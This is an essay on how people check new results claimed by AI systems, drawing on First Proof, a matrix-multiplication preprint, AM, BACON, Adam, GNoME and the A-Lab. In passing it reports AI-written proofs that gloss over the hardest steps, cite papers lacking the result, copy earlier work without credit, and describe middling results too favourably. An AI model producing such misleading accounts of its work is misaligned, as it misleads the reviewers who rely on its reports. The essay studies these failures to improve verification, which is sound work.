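# Checking new claims from AI systems that know more than their evaluators

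## What has to be checked when an AI system reports something new

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, candidate materials, biological hypotheses and reports of security flaws that the people responsible for checking them could not have found themselves. A result like this becomes a claim when an AI system or its developer presents it as knowledge, and someone then has to decide whether to believe it. Scientists have long checked claims by repeating one another's experiments, refereeing one another's papers and arguing. These methods developed among people of roughly equal competence, and they are harder to rely on when the checker knows less about the subject than the system that made the claim.

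In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research under the name First Proof. They had proofs but had not published them. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted the attempts on 14 February, when it thought the attempt on problem 2 was probably right. By 20 February, when it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company had read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis and believed the attempt was wrong. In between, its staff had found no fatal error in the argument, which was in a specialised field, but could not confirm it. The organisers could help because they already had a proof, which nobody has when a result is new to everyone.

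### Five questions inside the word "verified"

When people call a result verified, they may mean that it is true, that its wording matches what the proof or experiment shows, that it is new, that it matters, or that it was produced the way its makers describe. A result can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

The simplest thing to check is correctness, meaning whether the claim is true or the proof is valid, regardless of who found it or when. The attempt on problem 2 failed this check.

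A valid proof may still prove something other than what its makers announce, which is a failure of statement fidelity. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, and a long-standing conjecture held that the exponent could come down to 2. The preprint puts it at exactly 9/4, which would make the conjecture false, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI also released a version of the argument in Lean, a program that checks each logical step mechanically. But Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that the Lean theorem covers only procedures that never divide, while the theorem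 in the paper allows division. The gap may be easy to close, but the machine check does not verify the theorem as the paper states it.

A result is novel if it was absent from the existing record, which is a stronger condition than being unknown to the people checking it. When the First Proof organisers tried language models on their own ten problems, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Reaching a result that people had already found is rediscovery, whether the system derived it afresh or recalled it. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", so even a careful reader may have to judge how new a result is rather than whether it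 is new.

The standard for whether a result matters is looser still. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) notes that anyone can chain a few known facts into a correct new one, but finding an interesting one is hard, and researchers judge interest partly by taste and fashion. Developers can overestimate or underestimate a result's importance. For example, on the way to its main theorem, the matrix preprint proves a lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. This bound grows faster than the length of the list, whereas every earlier bound of its type was linear. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

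The last thing to check is provenance, the record of how a result came about: the prompts, data, human help, failed attempts and computing used. OpenAI was candid about its February attempts. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand passages after experts had commented, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts by hand. These details don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they matter a good deal when judging the model, since a system that gets a problem right once in several tries, with a person choosing, differs from one that gets it right alone. Contributions become harder to trace as the conversation gets longer. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a theorem that emerges after hundreds or thousands of prompts and asks who contributed what.

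A second, stricter round of First Proof made it possible to measure how far these qualities diverge. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees and asked them to give most weight to correctness, but also to assess novelty, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. Three of the four AI systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. Several of the solutions followed that paper's phrasing line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. In the third round, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions (First Proof, 2026). A public statement that goes beyond the evidence on truth, novelty, importance or the AI's own role is an overclaim,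 even if the theorem is correct.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

People can hope to oversee a more capable system because judging an answer often takes much less ability than producing it. Suppose a system reports that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. A reviewer can check this with one multiplication, since 89 × 100 is 8,900, and subtracting 89 × 3, or 267, leaves 8,633. Someone who starts from 8,633 alone and tries the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions, the last of them by 89. The gap is far larger for bigger numbers. Long multiplication of two 100-digit factors takes about 10,000 products of single digits, while someone searching for those factors has more than 10⁹⁷ primes of up to 100 digits to try. Better methods than trial division exist, but no published method for ordinary computers makes factoring nearly as fast as multiplying.

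The reviewer in this example does not need to trust the system or know how it found the factors. The check confirms only that 89 and 97 multiply to the given number, so a claim that they are its prime factors would also require testing whether each is prime.

A claim that something does not exist comes with no example to check. If a system reports that 8,641 is prime, there is no pair of factors to multiply, so the reviewer must repeat the search or rely on a theorem about primes. The matrix result includes both kinds of claim. The claim that the exponent is at most 9/4 rests on a procedure whose steps a reader can count, and Shpilka (2026) had written one out by late October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November claim is that no procedure does better, and a reader can check it only by checking the argument.

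The advantage starts to shrink with arguments, because one bad step invalidates a proof and the reader has to inspect every step. AI-written proofs can make this awkward. In First Proof's second round, which used problems with human solutions of at most eight pages, referees told Abouzaid and colleagues that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. In the same article, Abouzaid names the difficulty of checking as one of the round's main findings.

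In the empirical sciences, a model can propose a drug target in minutes, but the laboratory work and clinical trial needed to check it take as long as ever. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, calls this a verification bottleneck, because hypotheses multiply while experiments, trials and peer review do not speed up to match. No calculation can confirm that a result is important, and a reviewer who cannot follow the field has no easy way to tell whether the result is deep.

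### Four sources of evidence

The evidence available to a reviewer comes mainly from formal proof, experiment, literature searches and expert judgement, which check different things.

| | Is it true? | Stated faithfully? | Is it new? | Does it matter? | Produced as reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, in mathematics | No | No | No | No |
| Experiment | Yes, under the conditions tested | No | No | Shows the size of an effect | Only by rerunning the system |
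| Literature search | May expose a conflict with known results | No | Can disprove, cannot prove | Shows who has worked on the problem | May expose copying |
| Expert judgement | Yes, with errors | Yes | Within the expert's reading | Yes, though experts differ | Only with the logs |

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about sphere packing both have formal proofs.

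The software for this is called a proof assistant, and the most popular one is Lean. A mathematician or an AI system writes the statement and the proof as code, which is called formalization, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the ordinary one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the program, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the lines as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert spots this at once, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom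 proved in Lean in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that for anyone who has not studied the proof, this belief is basically an appeal to authority. His description is right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Mathematicians already rely on colleagues for most of what they use outside their own specialities, and a mechanical checker is much more consistent than a tired colleague.

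Experiments show whether claims about nature are true, provided that someone interprets the measurements correctly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for meaningful results and describe middling results too favorably. It recommends working from the raw data instead of a model's interpretation of it.

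A literature search mainly helps check whether a claim is new. A single earlier paper shows that it isn't, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. Torres summarises a test in which the sociologist René Bekkers asked fifteen AI search tools to find 48 known replication studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third and all fifteen together found half, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a claim is new.

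Expert judgement can check more than the other three, but it is also the scarcest. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) treat it as the essence of proof. They argue, as they did with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that a theorem warrants belief only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it, and that this process depends on limited human attention. The point about attention is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument conflates two of the five questions, because a proof can be valid before anyone has absorbed it, though it may be of little use until then.

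None of the four can establish provenance without information about how the system ran. For First Proof's second round, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves. They started fresh machines, gave each system the same file of problems and up to 24 hours without human input, and kept the logs. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes a more general argument for observable workflows. Colleagues can exclude a scientist who cheats, but this sanction doesn't apply to an AI agent. A model's explanation may also differ from the process that produced the result.

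### Contamination and scalable oversight

Contamination is the presence of the answer, or a close variant of it, in what a model was trained on or given. It doesn't make a right answer wrong, but it means the answer is no longer good evidence that the model can find new ones. It is also easy to miss. The first First Proof problem was written by a Fields medallist who helped design the test, yet an archived copy of his website contained a sketch of the proof. The models Scientific American describes still failed to fill in the gaps. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) tried to limit contamination by keeping models offline and asking them to predict the findings of papers from the previous six months, after the models' training had ended. This prevents models from recalling the published paper, though perhaps not an earlier preprint or conference talk.

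Scalable oversight methods aim to let people, or weaker models, supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. A simpler option is to have another language model grade the work, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) assumes that such judges cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid, and that experts must make the final decision. The problem is then how to use the experts' time. An automatic filter has to reject some results to save them any time, but valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one by mistake may lose an important discovery.

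### Whether a system without understanding can be a discoverer

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can discover anything, even when its claim is true, new and important. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* that current systems cannot. On this view, discovery is an achievement that requires competence in the field and some reflective grasp of that competence. A Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace therefore did not discover it, despite the great value of the find. A model that produces a correct prediction from patterns in its training data, without grasping why it matters, is more like that child than like an archaeologist.

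Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply that these capacities are typical of human discoverers but not essential to discovery. Their main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, noticed an odd recurring trace on the chart recorder of a radio telescope. She could not explain it and learned its significance from others, yet everyone agrees that she discovered the pulsar. They propose to judge discovery by success in revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. By that standard, they credit the system of Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024) with a discovery. In that system, a language model wrote candidate rules for packing items into bins and a program scored them. After about a million rounds, the system produced a rule that beat the standard ones and that no one had considered before.

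The pulsar example is less decisive than they make it. Bell Burnell could tell that the trace differed from the rest of the recording and knew to pursue it, which a defender of the competence requirement can reasonably count as competence. Their own account also has to explain why the farmers who dug up China's Terracotta Army in 1974 did not discover it. They argue that the farmers exposed the figures by accident and so did not succeed at revealing a gap, but it is hard to separate success from accident here without again requiring some kind of skill. The competence view, however, has the uncomfortable consequence that the packing rule, an important finding, has no discoverer, because the human researchers did not devise it and the system does not qualify.

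Duede is stricter about proof than about discovery. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, and that a machine-checked text nobody follows does not give them that. The two positions are compatible, because a system might deserve credit for a finding that its readers do not understand.

People who check claims can mostly leave the question of credit for later, since a theorem's truth doesn't depend on its author's competence. But Duede and Friedman concede that requiring scientists to understand their findings was useful in practice. A scientist who must explain why a finding matters has done some of the work of sorting important findings from unimportant ones before anyone else spends time on it. When an AI system can't explain why its results matter, the people who receive them have to do that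 sorting.

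## AM, BACON and the Robot Scientist Adam: rediscovery and the first tests of new claims

Computer programs were reporting discoveries decades before language models existed. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that started from elementary set theory and arrived at numbers, primes and a good deal of arithmetic. Around the same time Pat Langley, working with Herbert Simon and others, began building BACON, which recovered physical laws from tables of measurements. Nearly everything these programs produced was already in textbooks, so their judges could usually see at once whether a result was correct. They argued about whether the program or its designer had found it.

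### How AM worked

AM stored each mathematical concept as a record with 25 slots, such as definition, examples and generalisations. It started with 115 concepts, including sets, union and equality, and most of their slots were empty. As Lenat explains in *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), all the program did was pick a slot and try to fill it. Sometimes this produced a new concept, with its own empty slots.

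AM used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to generalize a concept that had very few examples. When AM tested equality on random pairs of sets, hardly any pair was equal, so it weakened the definition. One of the weaker versions meant "has the same length as", and AM built the natural numbers on that. Another heuristic was to look at whatever gives a function its extreme values. For the function that lists a number's divisors, this includes numbers with very few divisors, such as the primes.

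The heuristics also put tasks on an agenda and attached reasons to each one. AM turned each task's reasons into a numerical rating and always took the highest-rated task. In a run that Lenat printed, one task was to consider numbers with few divisors. AM found that only 1 has a single divisor, then listed 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All the numbers with three, such as 49, were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. The program raised its interest ratings for the concepts involved. The person watching then renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

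AM went on to unique factorisation, which says that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, and to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove anything, but tried patterns on examples and kept those that held. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, nevertheless reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including unique factorisation. Unique factorisation is a theorem, but AM had only the same kind of evidence for it as for Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved.

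### How Lenat judged the results

Lenat gave a more sober account in a chapter of his thesis, a later version of which survives as *Evaluating AM* (1978). Of 200 new concepts, he judged about 130 acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen significant. He called the remaining sixty or seventy losers. One of these was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, True or False, into a third.

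The handbook article reports about 300 new concepts, half of them (about 150) well known in mathematics. The thesis chapter reports only two dozen significant concepts, though being well known was one of the marks of significance. The figures may come from different runs, or Lenat, who sorted the concepts himself, may have applied a looser standard in the article.

Two of AM's ideas struck Lenat as entirely new. One was the class of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM picked out a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat developed this into a small theory by hand. One such regularity is that a larger prime never appears more often than a smaller one. For example, 18 (2 × 3²) also has six divisors, but swapping its exponents gives 12 (2² × 3), which is smaller. Lenat later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined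 the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity as AM. Ramanujan's results overlapped only partly with Lenat's, so some of the theory may still have been new. But the handbook article, which Lenat drafted a few months after this version of the chapter, lists a new result about these numbers among AM's main successes and does not mention Ramanujan.

The other idea was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry. If a list contains the angles of 0 and 1 degrees and every angle below 180 with a prime number of degrees, then any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles from the list. This is true, but it follows quickly from the conjecture, since every angle lies within one degree of an even number. The idea may have been new, and Lenat's description of it as cute seems fair.

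For an idea to count as new, Lenat wanted it to be unknown to both the program's author and its user, because the author's heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge" and the user's guidance might also help the program reach it. Later in the chapter, he writes that AM's heuristics and starting concepts in some sense encode its discoveries. When he removed the concept of equality, for instance, AM no longer reached numbers.

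The natural way to investigate this was to record which heuristics led to which discoveries. Lenat thought of this experiment but could not easily run it, because he had combined many of the heuristics into large chunks of code.

### The published description and the program

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) published a criticism based on this kind of difficulty. They objected to research that rests on large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content may not be clear, and used AM as their example. The thesis describes AM as a simple loop that applies a few hundred separate rules. Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out from the published rules how the program ran, and kept finding things that did not fit. For example, they asked how a rule could have a condition that began "After trying to".

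Lenat conceded most of the details. The roughly 240 rules he had presented were in fact about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large. He maintained that the loop was as simple as he had described and that the complications lay inside the rules. But he agreed that the passages his critics found obscure were central to how AM worked. These passages dealt with writing and testing small programs in Lisp, the programming language AM itself used. This concession matters more than the miscounted rules, because a reader of the thesis could easily credit the mathematical heuristics with work that the code-writing machinery had done.

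Lenat and Brown replied to the critique in the same journal issue, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They still regarded the heuristics as AM's source of power, but they now gave a crucial role to representation, the form in which the program held its concepts. The step from equality to length shows what they meant. A Lisp program can define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition that the first items match leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a definition often gives another sensible definition.

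This advantage disappeared when Lenat tried to have a program improve its own heuristics. He reports in *EURISKO* that the same kinds of change almost always turned a heuristic into a useless rule. Lenat and Brown concede that AM stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and that teaching a program to find them was much harder than they had expected. Their defence convincingly explains why AM worked at all, but it also supports their critics, because the choice of Lisp was another way the designer had shaped the findings, and a much less visible one than the list of starting concepts.

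Eurisko, AM's successor, stored its heuristics as concepts so that it could modify them too. In 1981 it won a national tournament of Traveller, a space combat game, with a fleet based on principles that it had discovered "with some help from its inventor", as the journalist George Johnson wrote. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent. Such an estimate is hard to check, but few developers have offered one.

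Outsiders never settled why AM had succeeded. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. In the same year the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. For decades outsiders could not easily do those studies. Lenat's thesis gave the program's location on Stanford's computers, but he later said that he had kept no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer who goes by the name White_Flame recounts finding the code for both programs in a public archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes to the code, so the follow-up studies may now be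 possible.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is far easier to inspect, because a person can do its work with a pocket calculator. It needs three rules to find Kepler's third law. If a quantity is constant, BACON reports it as a law. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them.

The table gives each planet's average distance from the Sun, D, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to orbit, P, in years. The last three columns show the quantities that BACON's rules create from D and P.

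| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet to within a small tolerance. This is Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

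David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that BACON's designers had done the hard part by giving the program only the figures it needed, in the form it needed. They suggested that Kepler might have taken hours instead of thirteen years if he had begun with a clean list of distances and periods and an instruction to find a formula.

How much this objection proves depends on what the designers' choice of columns saved the program. If they had added eight irrelevant columns, such as each planet's brightness and colour, BACON would have started with 45 pairs of columns instead of one. A computer can easily try them all, although with only six planets it would also find more coincidences. But the objection is right about the distance column, because extra computing could not make up for its absence. An average distance from the Sun is an obvious thing to tabulate only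 for someone who already thinks that the planets go round the Sun. An astronomer who listed distances from the Earth would have figures that change from month to month, and BACON's rules would find no constant in them.

Simon and his colleagues had never said that BACON did everything Kepler did. Their 1987 book treated finding a law in given data as one part of discovery, and described other programs for other parts. Yulin Qin and Simon also gave the planetary figures to 14 students without telling them what the numbers measured, and four of them found the law. The ten failures suggest that the search is not trivial even with the right columns. But the students were ordinary ones, so the four successes suggest that this search was not what occupied Kepler for years. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, takes the modest view that BACON was important because it gave a computational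 account of part of the discovery process; if so, the objection limits what BACON showed but doesn't refute it.

In the table, Mercury's 0.998 is off because the inputs have only three decimals, but Jupiter's 1.001 reflects a real effect. In Newton's theory the value depends on the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. BACON has no theory of gravity, so it must treat both deviations as noise. Modern programs that search for equations have the same problem. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty of distinguishing scientifically meaningful formulas from those that merely fit the data as a bottleneck. One remedy they discuss, AI-Descartes, generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to check them against known theory, but it works only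 for certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences.

### What a rediscovery is worth

A rediscovery is evidence of a system's ability to the extent that the system worked out the answer itself. BACON was helped by the choice of columns in its data table, and AM by its heuristics, its starting concepts and Lisp. For a language model, the help usually comes from the training data, so researchers later tested Google's AI co-scientist on a biological result they had not yet published. Even a rediscovery made with such help can teach something about method, as BACON's did by showing that three simple rules are enough to get from the planetary table to Kepler's law.

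A rediscovery does little to test whether anyone could have recognised the result as valuable without already knowing it. Lenat could pick out primes from AM's 200 concepts because every mathematician knows about primes. AM also rated the concepts itself, and its final ratings put the ones Lenat judged to be losers far below the winners in all but two cases. This counts in AM's favour, but the agreement is unsurprising because Lenat also wrote the rules behind the ratings.

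### Adam: hypotheses with unknown answers

Ross King's group built the Robot Scientist Adam to study the genes of baker's yeast, and did not know the answers to the questions it worked on. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. It worked on orphan enzymes. Biologists believe yeast has these enzymes because the reactions they drive take place, but do not know which genes encode them.

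Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism. For each orphan enzyme, it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme. Adam predicted that a strain without the gene would grow differently from normal yeast when its food contained certain substances connected with the enzyme's reaction. The robot took the strain from a freezer, grew it with and without those substances, and measured growth by how cloudy the culture became. Adam then revised the probability of the hypothesis and chose further experiments.

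In 2009 King and his colleagues reported 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the growth experiments supported 12 hypotheses for which the team knew of no earlier evidence. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance, so luck is a poor explanation for the result as a whole.

Growth is still indirect evidence, since removing a gene can affect a cell for many reasons. The researchers checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam had linked three genes to one enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the proteins these genes encode and showed that they drive the expected reaction. This evidence is much stronger, but it covers only one of the 13 enzymes.

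The team also searched the literature on all 20 genes and found that other scientists had already published strong evidence for six of the hypotheses. Adam had wrongly treated those enzymes as orphans because the database behind its model was incomplete. The six hypotheses were therefore not new, but they were a better test of Adam than anything AM or BACON had passed, because the answers existed but were missing from Adam's model and apparently unknown to its designers. Adam did have some help, since genes from other organisms narrowed the search.

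King's group shaped Adam's findings at least as much as Lenat shaped AM's. They chose the organism, the experiment and the only form a hypothesis could take, so Adam could not propose that the model was wrong about which reactions yeast needs. But the narrow form let everyone agree beforehand on which results would count against a hypothesis, and yeast experiments could produce those results whatever the designers hoped. The group also kept a formal record linking 6.6 million growth measurements to the hypotheses they tested. A sceptic could trace a conclusion of Adam's to the cultures behind it, whereas even Lenat could not easily trace AM's discoveries to its rules.

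## GNoME and the A-Lab: predicted and synthesised materials

King's group could look up all 20 of Adam's hypotheses in the literature by hand. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on new materials that made claims far harder to look up. Google DeepMind reported that a system called GNoME had found 381,000 new stable crystals. A group at Berkeley led by Gerbrand Ceder reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. GNoME predicted its crystals by calculation, while the A-Lab produced physical powders, so the two claims needed different checks.

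### What "stable" means in a calculation

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained neural networks to estimate the energy of a crystal. GNoME generated candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals, and the networks selected the promising ones. The researchers then computed their energies with density functional theory, the standard approximate method in quantum chemistry, and used the results to train the networks further. After six rounds, the calculations confirmed more than 80 per cent of the selected structures, up from less than 6 per cent at the start.

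A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other listed compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, taking the pure elements as zero, and someone proposes A₃B. The same four atoms could form one AB and two spare atoms of A, with an average energy of −200 meV per atom. If the calculation gives A₃B an energy of −210 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV, but at −190 meV it should break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull.

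This result depends on which other compounds are on the list. If someone later adds a compound A₂B at −290 meV, then A₂B and a spare A average −217.5 meV, which is lower than A₃B's −210 meV, so A₃B is no longer stable. In the same way, about 2.2 million of GNoME's structures were stable relative to earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained on the hull once the researchers had compared them with one another. When they recalculated compounds of two or three elements with a more accurate method, 84 per cent stayed stable.

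The best experimental evidence for GNoME's predictions was that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals. GNoME had started from databases as they stood in March 2021, so these matches work like a temporal holdout, a test in which a system uses only knowledge from before a certain date to predict later results. The matches show that some predictions were right, but they cannot give a success rate, because chemists seldom publish compounds they failed to make.

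### How the A-Lab made and identified its powders

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose the A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. The targets were compounds on or within 10 meV of the hull that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning that they were absent from the ICSD, the main catalogue of experimental crystal structures.

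A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the reactions seen so far to choose another recipe. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, it chose a route that avoided two intermediate products with almost no tendency to react further, which raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

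The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify its products. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing between the crystal's layers of atoms, and the strength of each peak depends on which atoms sit where. A neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated ones to identify the likely compounds. A second program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which calculated the pattern those compounds should produce and adjusted their proportions, dimensions and other properties until it matched the measured pattern as closely as possible.

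A close match does not prove that the compound is the right one, since a different structure may fit equally well. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they trained the second program on eight patterns from a single compound and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch in few steps. The reward did not depend on whether the answer made chemical sense.

### One compound, from claim to reinterpretation

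Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, re-examined all the A-Lab's reported products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024). They found that the most common problem was confusion between ordered and disordered compounds. In an ordered compound each element has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one two similar elements share positions more or less at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered versions, because the usual calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom at a position.

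Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the confusion arises. Magnesium oxide has the same structure as table salt, and in the predicted compound nickel replaces every fourth magnesium atom in a regular pattern. The robots heated magnesium oxide and nickel oxide to 1,000 °C but failed to make the compound. The staff then reground the powder by hand, heated it again and reported a pure product. This was one of two compounds made with manual help, which brought the A-Lab's total from 41 to 43.

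The regular pattern of nickel should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured data have no such peak. The structure file published with the paper also lacks the predicted arrangement, because it shows magnesium and nickel sharing positions. The size of the crystal's repeating unit indicates that the powder was magnesium oxide with nickel in place of some of the magnesium. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. This puts the sample about 26 per cent of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the 25 per cent nickel in the formula.

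So the A-Lab's staff had made a compound with the right composition, but it was a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for decades. The A-Lab's amended supplement cites a 1992 paper on these mixtures that covers the same composition. This is unsurprising because the stability calculation applies at absolute zero, and heat favours disorder. At 1,000 °C, completely random mixing of magnesium and nickel in these proportions lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom, three times the amount by which a target could lie above the hull.

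X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of a compound. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has only one electron fewer than an antimony atom, so the two forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data with the disordered form, known since the 1980s, plus some tin oxide. This does not rule out the ordered form, as they acknowledge for such cases. They argue that anyone who claims a new compound has to show that known ones cannot explain the data, which seems right.

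### The counts, the replies and the correction

Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 24 there was no evidence for the predicted ordering of atoms, in 18 the fit was very poor, in eight the published structure differed from the predicted one, and three were compounds already in the catalogue. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆ they got a better fit from two starting materials and two known compounds. They had to digitise the published plots to make their fits, and did not claim that these were definitive. They concluded that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted and that none of its products was new.

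The exception among the 36 was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which mineralogists reported as a natural mineral in 2023, after Ceder's group had submitted its paper. The compound was no longer new when the paper appeared, but the A-Lab's designers could not have taken it from that report. It is therefore better evidence for the predictions than a count of zero new materials suggests.

According to Leeman and colleagues, Ceder's group soon conceded that the A-Lab fell short of human standards, but maintained that it offered a quick way to prove that a substance can be made. In the formal *Author Correction* of 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one compound that they had included in the training data by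 mistake and refitted the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. *Nature* had referees review the new analysis.

| What counts as a success | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| A new compound | 41 of 58 | The original paper |
| The target, ordered or partly disordered, known or not | 36 of 57 | Szymanski and colleagues |
| The compound as predicted, known or not | 3 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |
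| The compound as predicted, and new | 0 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |

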